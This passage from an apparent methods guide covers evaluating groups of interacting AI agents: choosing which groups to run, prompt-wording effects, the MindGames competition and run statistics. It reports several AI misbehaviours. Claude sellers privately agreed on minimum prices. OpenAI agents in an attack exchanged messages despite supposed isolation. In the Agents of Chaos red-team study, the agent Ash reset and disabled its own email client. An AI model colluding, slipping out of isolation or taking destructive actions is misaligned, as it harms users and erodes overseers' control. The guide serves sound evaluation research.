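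A more recent comparison suggests that adaptive choice doesn't always help much. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) had each method repeatedly pick a task and two agents, observe the agents' noisy scores and report a ranking. The agents did not interact, but the results still matter for groups because an evaluator who compares several focal agents can treat each set of counterparts as a task. The table gives the average error over 10,000 rounds in finding and ordering the best three of eight agents, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible).

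| Method | Choice of tasks | Error, artificial data | Error, Atari games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Random | 0.003 | 0.242 |
| Elo rating | Random | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization, which seeks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise results | Random | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Proportional representation | A subset chosen to represent the rest | 0.009 | 0.045 |

Simple averaging was as good as any method on the artificial data and the worst on Atari. Choosing a representative subset of tasks did best when agents ranked very differently from one artificial task to another, with an error of 0.037 compared with 0.049 for averaging, but it was unremarkable on Atari. In these experiments, how an evaluator combined results often mattered more than what they chose to run. But Lanctot and colleagues point out that only a few of their methods adapted the choice of tasks.

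Methods built for ranking can also stop too early for a safety test. If X earns clearly more when it fixes prices with Y and Z, the algorithm quickly settles the comparisons involving those groups and moves on to closer ones. Five incidents in 20 runs would be enough to show that something is wrong, but they are compatible with a true rate from 9% to 49%. The evaluator can change the stopping rule to stop testing a group only when its failure rate is clearly above or below the acceptable limit. This saves runs on the dangerous groups, but a safe group still needs about 300 clean runs to show a rate below 1%. If most groups are safe, the total therefore stays close to 66,000 runs.

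### Estimating the results of groups that nobody ran

An evaluator can also run some of the groups and calculate the results for the rest. For two-player games, the results form a matrix with a row and a column for each agent. Each entry is the row agent's average payoff against the column agent. The rank of the matrix is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding. For example, if each payoff equals the difference between the two agents' skills, the rank is at most 2, however many agents there are.

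*Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2021) assumes that agents with similar skills earn similar payoffs, which would keep the rank of the payoff matrix low. The method runs a random selection of pairs, finds a matrix of a chosen low rank r that fits the results, and uses it to estimate the payoffs for the remaining pairs. In theory, n agents require on the order of n × r × log n pairs instead of n². Ignoring a constant factor that the theory leaves open, 1,000 agents and a rank of 5 would require about 35,000 pairs instead of a million. Ten agents and a rank of 2 would require about 46 pairs out of 100, so the method offers little to an evaluator with only ten models.

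In tests on real games, Du and colleagues needed 60% to 80% fewer entries. But many of the full payoff matrices whose ranks they list are not low-rank. The matrix for 888 agents playing the video game StarCraft had rank 888, the highest possible, though they could still approximate it with a matrix of rank 32. Such an approximation may be good enough for ranking agents, but it smooths out the results of unusual pairs, which are often the ones a safety evaluator wants to find.

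For instance, suppose every pair of buyers the evaluator ran in a two-buyer market fixed prices 2% of the time. The simplest matrix that fits has 2% in every entry. If the one pair nobody ran fixes prices 60% of the time, the completed matrix will still give 2% for it. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, works through a similar case with a four-by-four matrix, where the completed matrix fits every known entry and has the lowest possible rank but is wrong.

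The method of Du and colleagues handles only two-player games, so it cannot detect behavior that needs three models. If X is harmful only when Y and Z are both present, even a fully measured matrix of pairs would not show it. Results for groups of four need a table with four dimensions. An evaluator could try to estimate the missing entries in that table too, but would again be assuming that no group is exceptional.

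Rowland and colleagues tried matrix completion on their soccer data. They suggested that adaptive sampling may suit evaluators who can run every group at least once, and that matrix completion may suit those who can't.

### Treating similar models as one

The assumption that similar agents get similar results also supports a simpler shortcut. The evaluator gives every model the same short set of tests, such as one game against each of several scripts, and clusters the models by their behavior. One model represents each cluster. If ten models fall into four clusters, the focal agent has C(6, 3) = 20 sets of counterparts instead of 220, and at 300 runs each the total falls from 66,000 to 6,000.

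This shortcut works only if models that behave alike in the short tests also behave alike in groups. Among Lee's sellers, Claude and Gemini were about equally collusive with their own copies but had opposite effects in mixed markets. An evaluator who sorted models by the first result would have put them in one cluster. The same problem can hide price fixing by X, Y and Z. If Z is in a cluster represented by W, the evaluator never runs X, Y and Z together.

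The evaluator can check a cluster by swapping its members in a few of the groups. If replacing W with Z from the same cluster changes the result, the evaluator should test the two separately.

### Searching for the worst group

An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether a dangerous group exists can search for one. A simple search starts with X and three random counterparts. The evaluator tries replacing each counterpart in turn with each of the other nine models, which takes up to 27 swaps, and keeps the swap that gives the worst result. The evaluator repeats this from the new group until no swap makes the result worse, then starts again with new random counterparts.

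This search works well if danger builds up gradually. If Y alone lowered the bids a little, the search would keep Y and then discover the effect of adding Z. In the hypothetical case, though, Y alone changes nothing, so the search has nothing to guide it unless it starts from a group that already contains Y or Z. About 45% of random starting groups do. With five random starts, there is a 95% chance that at least one group contains Y or Z, but testing those groups and their swaps could mean running as many as 140 of the 220 possible groups, which saves little.

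Chance also makes the worst group look worse than it is. If all 220 groups fixed prices in 5% of runs and the evaluator ran each one 20 times, three or four groups would probably show at least four incidents, an apparent rate of 20% or more. The evaluator should therefore run the worst group again and report only the new runs.

The worst case also does not indicate how agents do in general. The comparison by Lanctot and colleagues included Nash averaging, which rates agents against a mix of tasks chosen to keep their scores low. On the artificial data, its ranking error was 0.124, about 40 times that of simple averaging, because the difficult tasks were not representative of the rest. A search for the worst group has the same bias by design. It can prove that a dangerous group exists, but it cannot estimate how often users will meet one, and finding none does not prove that all groups are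 safe.

### Covering every pair of models

Software testers have long faced a similar counting problem, because a program may have to work with many combinations of settings. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), including researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give an example with two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols. There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of settings:

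- Windows, Intel, IPv4
- Windows, AMD, IPv6
- Linux, Intel, IPv6
- Linux, AMD, IPv4

A plan like this is called a covering array. It works if most faults depend on only one or two particular settings. Kuhn and colleagues found that about 40% of failures in one web server depended on a single setting, and another 30% on a combination of two. Almost 90% depended on three or fewer. Across all the software they examined, the most settings any failure needed was six.

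For agents, the roles take the place of the settings. This small example covers four roles with three models, A, B and C. The row gives the model in role 1, the column gives the model in role 2, and each cell gives the models in roles 3 and 4.

| Role 1 | Role 2: A | Role 2: B | Role 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, A | B, C | C, B |
| B | B, B | C, A | A, C |
| C | C, C | A, B | B, A |

For any two roles, the nine cells contain every pair of models exactly once. If only pairs matter, these nine assignments can replace all 81. In 1959, mathematicians found such a table for ten models, which Leonhard Euler had conjectured was impossible. It has 100 cells, so 100 assignments cover every pair of models in every pair of the four roles, whereas a complete test needs 10,000. No plan can cover them all with fewer than 100, because any two roles have 100 possible pairs of models.

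The plan's weakness is behavior that requires three particular models in three particular roles. There are 4,000 such combinations (four choices of three roles, with 1,000 combinations of models for each). Each of the 100 assignments contains four of them, so the plan covers 400 and misses 90%. If price fixing requires X in role 1, Y in role 2 and Z in role 3, the evaluator will probably never see it, even though the plan tests every pair of the three models in those roles.

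Covering every combination of models in any three of the four roles takes 1,000 assignments. The evaluator numbers the models from 0 to 9, runs through all combinations for the first three roles, and gives the fourth role to the model whose number is the last digit of the sum of the other three. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, by Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, describes free tools that construct such plans for less regular cases.

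If the roles are interchangeable and only X is under test, there is a much cheaper plan. The evaluator writes the other nine models in a square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| D | E | F |
| G | H | I |

The square's three rows, three columns and six diagonals (continuing at the opposite edge, as in B, F, G) make 12 sets of three counterparts. Adding X to each set gives 12 groups. Any two of the nine models, Y and Z, appear together in exactly one set, so one of the groups contains X, Y and Z.

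| Plan | Groups | Runs at 300 per group |
|---|---|---|
| All role assignments | 10,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Every three models in every three roles | 1,000 | 300,000 |
| Every two models in every two roles | 100 | 30,000 |
| X with every set of three counterparts | 220 | 66,000 |
| X with every two of the other nine models | 12 | 3,600 |

The evaluator still needs 300 runs per group to rule out rare behavior. Software testers can run each combination of settings once because a fault usually appears every time its settings come together, but agents may behave well in one run and badly in the next. Common behavior takes fewer runs to detect. If X, Y and Z fix prices in half of their markets, five runs have a 97% chance of revealing it, and the 12 groups need only 60 runs in total.

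The plan with 12 groups still has gaps. No model appears twice in the same market, so the evaluator has to add such markets separately, beginning with four copies of X. Y and Z also appear with X in only one group, and the remaining buyer in that group might prevent price fixing. Repeating the plan with the nine models in a different order will usually put a different buyer with Y and Z. If price fixing depends on three particular counterparts as well as X, the plan includes only 12 of the 84 possible sets of three different counterparts.

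## Setting up the environment

Any plan for choosing groups assumes that every group meets in the same environment, but the evaluator has to choose that environment too. Changing its rules, tools or wording can change the outcome even if the agents stay the same, and it is hard to predict which changes will matter.

### The same payoffs in different words

Researchers often study the effects of wording with small games such as the prisoner's dilemma, because they can keep the payoffs fixed and rewrite only the description. For *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 1,535 high-stakes stories, each with the payoff structure of one of six classic games. In one story, a defense minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Cobben and colleagues asked 15 models to choose for both sides and combined the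 two choices into an outcome.

When the models saw only the story, both sides cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. Cobben and colleagues then added the payoffs as numbers to these stories and to stories based on Chicken, a game in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The share of outcomes with the highest total payoff fell by 10.6 percentage points. When the models saw only the numbers, they defected in about 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas.

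These averages combine very different results from individual models. Adding the numbers lowered the results by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two others, hardly changed them for Claude 4.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, and raised them for Grok 4.1 Fast. One explanation, which *Framing the Game* (2025) also raises about an earlier experiment, is that models infer from a table of payoffs that they are playing a game. But the stories also mention stakes such as accidental war, which are missing from the numbers. Some models may therefore have been responding to missing information and not just to different wording.

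*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem. The researchers told agents in a prisoner's dilemma how similar they were to the other player. They then reworded the prompt to say how different the players were, so that "90% similar" became "10% different". Gemini and GPT behaved much as before, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemma now cooperated only when the prompt said the other player was 0% different.

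Even the order in which options are listed can affect how well agents coordinate. In one of Cobben and colleagues' games, two players succeed if they pick the same option without communicating. Models succeeded 85% of the time when both players saw the options in the same order, but their success rate fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points when the order was random. Many models tend to pick the first option, so a shared order helps copies of one model coordinate, much as the names of the colors helped the Hanabi agents.

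The largest effect came from changing the layout of the agents' personas (short descriptions of their characters), which most evaluators would consider a cosmetic change. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, and repeated each condition 30 times. Every persona described the agent as strategic and wanting to maximize its payoff. Only the layout varied, between a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. With GPT-5.2, pairs that received the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than pairs that received the paragraph.

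| Model | Effect of persona layout on cooperation |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 77 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 36 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | About 1 point |

A persona is strictly part of the agent, but in a test the evaluator often writes it together with the task.

Interaction seems to have magnified the effect. Ye and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 play against a program that always cooperates, so each cooperative move earns 3 points and each defection earns 5. Agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. This is the largest possible difference, so agents with the table must have defected in practically every round and agents with the paragraph in practically none. Agents with the list earned 1.46 points less per round than those with the table, which means they defected about 27% of the time. The list therefore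 reduced cooperation by about 27 percentage points against a partner that never retaliates, but by 76 percentage points when two agents with the list played each other. Each agent probably responded to the other's defections by defecting more.

Ye and colleagues then varied the description of the game. Agents cooperated more when the instructions called the two moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit". Changing how the prompt displayed the history of earlier rounds mostly shifted cooperation by less than 10 points. However, they ran both tests only with the paragraph persona. The 76-point gap implies that pairs with that persona already cooperated at least 76% of the time, which left little room for cooperation to rise. Both changes might have had larger effects with the list.

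*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that presenting a game as sharing between friends raises cooperation by about 31 points compared with presenting it as business. The estimate covers three models and four games, but it comes from reconstructed results of earlier work, so it deserves less weight than a new experiment would.

### Channels and group size

Communication can help agents in one game and harm them in another. Cobben and colleagues tested this with six models by describing extra arrangements in their prompts. A trusted mediator that recommended an action to each player raised the share of best outcomes by 31 points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In Chicken, the share of mutual crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Models that predicted the other driver would swerve often drove straight.

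Removing a channel may not stop agents from communicating. In a pricing experiment by Anthropic, between three and eight Claude agents sold the same product at the same cost. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without private messages, sellers still matched each other's prices, and they could still read a public listings board. An evaluator therefore has to consider everything that one agent can change and another can read, including files, prices and error messages. The OpenAI agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face exchanged messages even though they were supposed to be isolated, so evaluators should check that a test's boundaries hold.

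Too little communication can also cause problems. Anthropic asked agents to run jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. Agents that had no other way to coordinate flooded the system with requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests but accepted only 117 jobs.

Anthropic's largest test of group size asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. They worked for 12 hours. Anthropic repeated the experiment with five Claude models and three prompts:

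- a basic prompt told the agents to form teams and work together
- a second prompt specified the teams, such as programmers, artists and testers
- a third prompt made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it

Anthropic measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that the agents merged into the main version. This share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

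Newer models merged most of their changes even in large groups, but that did not always mean they worked together well. Anthropic also measured how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had very little of this shared code and avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared a lot of code and merged most of its changes. An evaluator who looked only at merged changes would have missed this difference.

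Anthropic reports that the three prompts made little difference, but this is harder to assess because it published the merge shares only as averages over the prompts. With every prompt, the games also ran at unplayable speeds and had interfaces nobody could understand. When every result is that poor, a better prompt may have no visible effect.

Still, turning a paragraph into a list changed cooperation by 76 points in the persona experiment, whereas here even appointing a chief executive seems to have changed little. Nobody could have ranked these factors correctly by how important they look, so an evaluator has to measure the effect of each one.

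### The MindGames competition

Rules for invalid moves can decide what a competition measures. The clearest evidence comes from MindGames, a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. *MINDGAMES* (2026), written by the organizers and participating teams, describes 944 agents from 76 teams that played 29,571 games on a text-based platform. Teams first improved their agents on an open online ladder, then froze them for a final stage of 4,264 games. One division allowed any model, and the other allowed only open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters.

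The agents played four games:

- In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, three players chat and then choose separately whether to cooperate with each opponent.
- In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among three battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a field wins it.
- In Codenames, two teams compete to find their own words on a board. One member of each team knows which words to find and gives one-word clues to the other.
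- In Secret Mafia, two of six players are secretly mafia and kill someone each night. By day, all the surviving players discuss who the mafia are and vote to eliminate a suspect.

Language models often break the rules of such games, for example by writing a move in the wrong format or using a word from the board as a clue. Each game handled these violations differently.

| Game | What happened after an invalid move | Final-stage games with a recorded error |
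|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | The software replaced it with "cooperate" | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | The player could retry once, but a second invalid move in a row lost the match | 8.5% |
| Codenames | An illegal clue ended the match immediately | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | A second invalid vote in a row removed the player; the software corrected errors by the doctor and the detective | 50.3% |

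The zero for the prisoner's dilemma does not prove that the agents followed the rules, because the software counted an agent as a cooperator whenever it couldn't read the agent's output. In the same game, Ye and colleagues allowed one retry and then recorded a move that was still unreadable as "defect". If an agent's final answer is unreadable in 10% of rounds, its measured cooperation rate will be 10 percentage points higher under the first rule than under the second, even before its opponents react to the recorded moves.

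The scoring rule in this game also weakened the dilemma. The player or players with the highest total score won 1 point, and everyone else lost 1. Three agents that always defect tie and all win, just as three agents that always cooperate do. Because mutual defection carried no penalty, the ranking is weak evidence of whether agents can cooperate for mutual gain.

In Codenames, errors ended a large share of the matches. In2AI, the highest-ranked small-model agent, gave an illegal clue in only 4 of its 69 matches, but other players' errors ended 34 of them. The second-ranked agent gave an illegal clue in 17 of its 69 matches. The ranking reflected both skill with words and the ability to follow the rules.

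The problem was worst in Secret Mafia. The top small-model agent, by the team RLGaming, made errors in 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129. Opponents' errors ended 61 games. Errors can end a game quickly because the mafia win as soon as they are as numerous as the other players. After the first night's killing, two mafia may face three others, so removing one of the three for invalid votes ends the game.

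The agent's rank therefore partly measured how well it survived other agents' errors. Its opponents were also unusual, since only about half of all final-stage Secret Mafia games contained an error. The organizers attribute the distortion to a few models that made exceptionally many errors. The same environment might have produced a more meaningful ranking with other opponents. In Codenames, the share of matches with an error fell from 85.4% on the online ladder to 38.6% in the final stage.

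Role assignment also affected the results, because agents won more often as mafia than in other roles. One team reported that its best system won about 60% of its games as an ordinary villager and between 88% and 96% as mafia. An evaluator who gave one agent the mafia role more often than another would make that agent look stronger.

The organizers propose two diagnostics that an evaluator can calculate from the logs of any such competition:

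1. the share of games with at least one error
2. the median point at which games broke off, as a fraction of their expected length

The organizers recommend reading a game's ranking as a measure of robustness to opponents' failures if its error rate is above about 30% and the median match broke off before half its expected length. Secret Mafia clearly meets both conditions. Half its matches had errors, and those that broke off lasted fewer than 3 turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12. Codenames also exceeds the error threshold, but its matches broke off relatively later, and the organizers treat its ranking as a mixture of skill and error avoidance.

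These limits come from the same four games they are meant to sort, so other competitions may need different ones. The diagnostics also fail when the software corrects invalid moves without recording them as errors. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, looks perfect by both measures. An evaluator should keep the original output and count every correction as an error, even if the game continues. The organizers have released a fixed pool of opponents that rarely make errors, which should reduce the problem in later tests.

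### Realism and repeatability

MindGames could run thousands of games because its environments were simple. Its agents had no email accounts, no access to a computer's files and no owner. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave up repeatability to study agents in more realistic conditions. In February 2026, they set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, tools and a lasting memory. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, where it could execute commands and rewrite its own instructions. The agents communicated by email and on the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with them and tried to make them fail.

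The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a fictional password secret from Ash's owner and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting the whole account, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved twice. Ash then disabled its own email client without properly checking that the password was gone.

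Few evaluators would have thought to include this case in a benchmark, because it depended on a missing tool, an insistent stranger and an agent able to break its own software. Shapira and colleagues wanted to discover such failures, not estimate how often they occur, and one example is enough to show that a failure is possible.

The same freedom makes the results hard to compare or repeat. On February 10, an upgrade to OpenClaw fixed scheduled tasks that had often failed to run, so the agents had different abilities before and after that date. The four agents that used Kimi K2.5 were on one Discord server, and the two that used Claude Opus 4.6 were on another. A difference between the two groups could come from the models, the agents' owners or the people who happened to attack each group.

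A live environment can also be unrepresentative. In this study, people initiated most of the agents' actions, and the setup went against OpenClaw's security advice not to give untrusted people access to an agent's communication channels. The results are good evidence about careless deployments but may exaggerate the risk in careful ones.

Live tests can reveal a failure, and controlled tests can then measure what causes it. For Ash, an evaluator could rebuild the mailbox and script the stranger's requests, then run the agent many times with and without a deletion tool. If the agent disabled its email client only when it lacked the tool, the evaluator would have found a cause of the failure and a simple remedy, which is to provide the tool.

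### Measuring the range of results

To find out how far a result depends on the environment, an evaluator can begin with one default environment and change it systematically:

1. List the features that could affect the result, including those that seem cosmetic, such as the order of the options and the treatment of invalid moves.
2. Decide which features are part of the claim.
3. Change one feature at a time and keep everything else at its default.
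4. Change features in combination.
5. Report the default result and the range across all settings.

The second step determines how to interpret a change in the result. Ye and colleagues illustrate it with a simulation of 100 social media users. When they slightly increased the share of initial connections between users with similar opinions, the share of interactions within the same opinion group rose from 46% to 54%. Connections are part of any claim about echo chambers, so the claim holds for some networks and not others. If a claim about cooperation reverses when the layout of a persona changes, the evaluator has probably measured a quirk of the setup, because layout is not part of that claim.

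Nobody can test every feature, so Ye and colleagues recommend starting with those closest to the mechanism behind the claim, trying several versions of each, and using models from more than one developer. The last point is especially important because an evaluator who tested persona layout only on DeepSeek would have concluded that it has no effect.

Changing one feature at a time can miss effects that need two changes together. Suppose that agents in the purchasing market fix prices in 5% of runs in the default environment, 8% with a private channel, 7% with a prompt that stresses profit, and 60% with both. The joint effect is the part of the result that the separate changes do not explain:

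joint effect = result with both − result with the first − result with the second + default result

Here it is 60 − 8 − 7 + 5 = 50 percentage points. Running only the third step would have suggested that the price-fixing rate never exceeds 8%.

With five features and two versions of each, there are 2^5 = 32 possible environments. Testing the default, the five single changes and the ten pairs of changes takes 16 environments. This reveals every joint effect of two features but can miss effects that appear only when three or more features change. If the evaluator also has to run many different groups in each environment, they may have to test the pairs on only a few of the groups.

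In the example, the evaluator would report a rate of 5% in the default environment and a range of 5% to 60% across the tested settings. An average would be misleading because nobody knows how often companies will use each setting. The evaluator should rerun the settings with the highest and lowest results, as with the worst group. The result for each setting should be published, as with each counterpart, because leaving out the settings with the worst results would make the range look narrower than it is.

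## Deciding how many runs are enough

Any rate an evaluator measures for one group or environment is an estimate from a limited number of runs. Its precision depends on the number of independent observations, and agents in the same run are not independent. If one buyer in the purchasing market holds its bids down and the other three follow, an evaluator who counts each buyer separately will record four cases of price fixing, but all four began with the first buyer's low bids.

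Statisticians use the term pseudoreplication for counting such cases separately. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives the example of a simulated network that carries a million packets of data in one run. All the packets share the same random conditions, so the researcher has tested the network once.

### What one run is worth

How much the extra agents in a run add depends on how alike they are. The design effect puts a number on this. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to work by Leslie Kish in 1965 on surveys that question several people from the same neighborhood:

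design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of agents per run, and ρ (rho) is the correlation within a run, the share of the outcome's total variation that lies between runs rather than between agents in the same run. If ρ is 0, agents in the same run are no more alike than agents from different runs, so each agent counts as an independent observation. If ρ is 1, all the agents in a run do the same thing, so the whole run counts as one observation.

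Suppose the evaluator runs the purchasing market 40 times with four buyers and records whether each buyer held its bids down. That gives 160 observations. If ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4, and the 160 observations provide as much information as 160 / 3.4 ≈ 47 independent ones.

Larger groups would hardly help. With eight buyers in each of 40 markets, the evaluator would have 320 observations, equivalent to about 48 independent ones. Running 80 markets of four buyers would also give 320 observations, but they would be equivalent to about 94 independent ones. A run is never equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent observations, or 1.25 in this example, however many agents take part.

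The 0.8 is invented, and measured values vary with the outcome being measured. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had groups of eight copies of one model discuss a budget for 30 rounds, and gave each copy a short personality questionnaire before and after. For the changes in the answers, ρ was between −0.08 and 0.13. At 0.13, eight agents provided about as much information as four independent ones.

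Zheng and colleagues advise counting each interacting group once, which is sound because an analysis of whole runs is valid whatever the value of ρ, the within-run correlation. Their main evidence that interaction breaks independence is that agents that talked changed their answers more than agents that did not. This does not establish dependence, because a shift that affects every run alike does not make agents within a run more similar to one another than to agents in other runs. Copies that spent the same effort writing alone also changed almost as much as those that talked, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

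Agents can become much more alike when they read each other's answers. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave math problems to teams of up to 30 agents, mostly using small open models. When 30 agents revised their answers after seeing everyone else's, the final answers were about as varied as those of 1.8 independent agents. When each agent saw only its own earlier answer, the figure was about 6. Both figures are low partly because a math problem has one right answer, on which good agents will agree anyway. The gap between the figures is more informative because the problems were the same. For teams that debated, mixing three model families raised the ceiling from about 1.8 to 2.9.

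Agents on one model can also act alike without reacting to each other. In Anthropic's experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name, but those 18 had come online at the same time, so they probably didn't copy each other. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured this kind of similarity by having models judge each item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

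When every run uses the same model, this similarity extends across runs. In a writing workshop that Anthropic set up, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. The design effect does not account for these shared habits, and more runs will not remove them. Forty runs with one model can describe that model well but provide no evidence about a market of other models.

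### How precise a rate is

Suppose that 12 of the 40 purchasing markets end in price fixing. The observed rate is 30%, but the true rate could be higher or lower. A Wilson interval gives the range of plausible rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 12 of 40 runs, the interval is 18% to 45%. An evaluator who counted buyers instead of runs, 48 of 160, would get 23% to 38%, which is narrower than the evidence justifies.

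| Runs | Runs with price fixing | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| 40 | 12 | 18% to 45% |
| 100 | 30 | 22% to 40% |
| 400 | 120 | 26% to 35% |

To halve the width of the interval, an evaluator needs roughly four times as many runs. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives similar results for rates near 50% but fails near 0% and 100%. If none of the 40 markets fixed prices, it would give an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 9%.

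The formula assumes that the 40 runs are independent draws from the markets the evaluator wants to describe. If they are four runs each of ten different groups of models, runs of the same group will probably be alike, and the design effect applies again, this time to runs within a group. If the correlation between runs of the same group is 0.5, the 40 runs are equivalent to 40 / 2.5 = 16 independent runs. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies the design effect in the same way to repeated attempts at the same programming task.

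Comparing two settings takes more runs than describing one. An evaluator needs about 40 runs in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 30% and 60%, and about 290 in each if the rates are 30% and 20%.

An experiment with very few runs cannot give a clear answer, even when the difference between conditions is large. Zheng and colleagues ran some conditions only three times each and compared them with a permutation test, which calculates how often randomly relabeling the runs would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Six runs can be divided into two sets of three in 20 ways. Even if every run in one condition scores higher than every run in the other, that division and its mirror image make up 2 of the 20, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.10. With four runs in each condition, it can fall to 2 in 70, or about 0.03, but only if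 the two conditions' scores do not overlap.

*When is Enough Enough?* (2026) proposes adding runs until the variance of the results stops changing. This suits outcomes that vary smoothly. But if one market in 50 collapses, the variance may look stable for 30 runs and then jump, and an evaluator who stopped at 30 would miss the collapse.

### When the average describes no run

Groups can turn small early differences into large final ones. Suppose four buyers each bid low whenever at least two of the four bids in the previous round were low. A market that opens with two low bids will have only low bids from the second round on, while a market that opens with one will have none, so a single buyer's opening bid can decide the outcome for everyone. If each opening bid is a coin toss, 11 of the 16 possible openings lead to low bids. The average share of low bids across markets therefore settles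 at 69%, even though the share in each market settles at either 0% or 100%.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, found the same pattern in groups of 24 language-model agents. In each interaction, two random agents separately chose a name, Q or M. They gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions, and the prompt did not mention a wider group.

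Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents with no memory had almost no preference between the names M and Q, choosing M 50.2% of the time. All 40 groups of these agents still agreed on a name. M won in 26 groups and Q in 14, so the 65% average for M doesn't describe any individual group.

With Llama 3.1, agents also started almost evenly divided, choosing M 50.8% of the time, but all 40 groups settled on M. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents responded to their history. After a match, an agent nearly always kept its name, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched. Agents treated the two names most differently after two mismatches in a row. An agent that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, the overall share of M had risen to 56%, and matches on M then reinforced it.

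An evaluator who ran one group of each model could easily have seen both settle on M. Only repeated runs show that the result was mostly chance with Claude and close to certain with Llama.

The outcomes can differ in ways that matter more than a name. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) simulated groups of 12 agents over ten generations. Agents met in pairs, and one could give some of its resources to the other, who received twice the amount given. All the agents could get rich if everyone gave, but each agent saved resources by giving nothing. Agents could see how their partners had recently treated others. After each generation, the richest half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

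Vallinder and Hughes ran each model five times, changing the random seed (the number that starts a random-number generator) so that each run made new random choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups developed cooperation in three of the five runs. In the first generation, agents in those three runs gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

The researchers suggest that cooperation never develops in a group that starts below some minimum level of generosity. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. If early generosity had nothing to do with success, the three successful runs would still be the three most generous at the start one time in ten. The growth could also come from new agents that tend to be more generous than the survivors they learned from. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a condition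 without selection to separate this tendency from the effect of survival.

Five runs also leave the rates very uncertain. The Wilson interval for three successes in five is 23% to 88%, so the paper's description of Claude's cooperation as "reliable" is too strong. All five GPT-4o groups failed to cooperate, but that is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 45%. More runs would have been affordable, at least by today's standards. A Claude run cost $10.21, so 40 runs would have cost about $408.

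The models in both studies are old. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four newer models and repeated its tests far more, with 4,800 simulation runs across 48 conditions. The outcomes depended more on which company had trained a model than on the model's generation.

### Seeds, length and rare outcomes

The evaluator should reduce each run to one result, such as whether the agents fixed prices, and then show how the results are distributed. Anthropic did this for the three agents that fought over a server by reporting the share of the 120 runs that ended in each outcome. Averaging the level of conflict across runs would have hidden which runs ended in a truce and which in a lockout.

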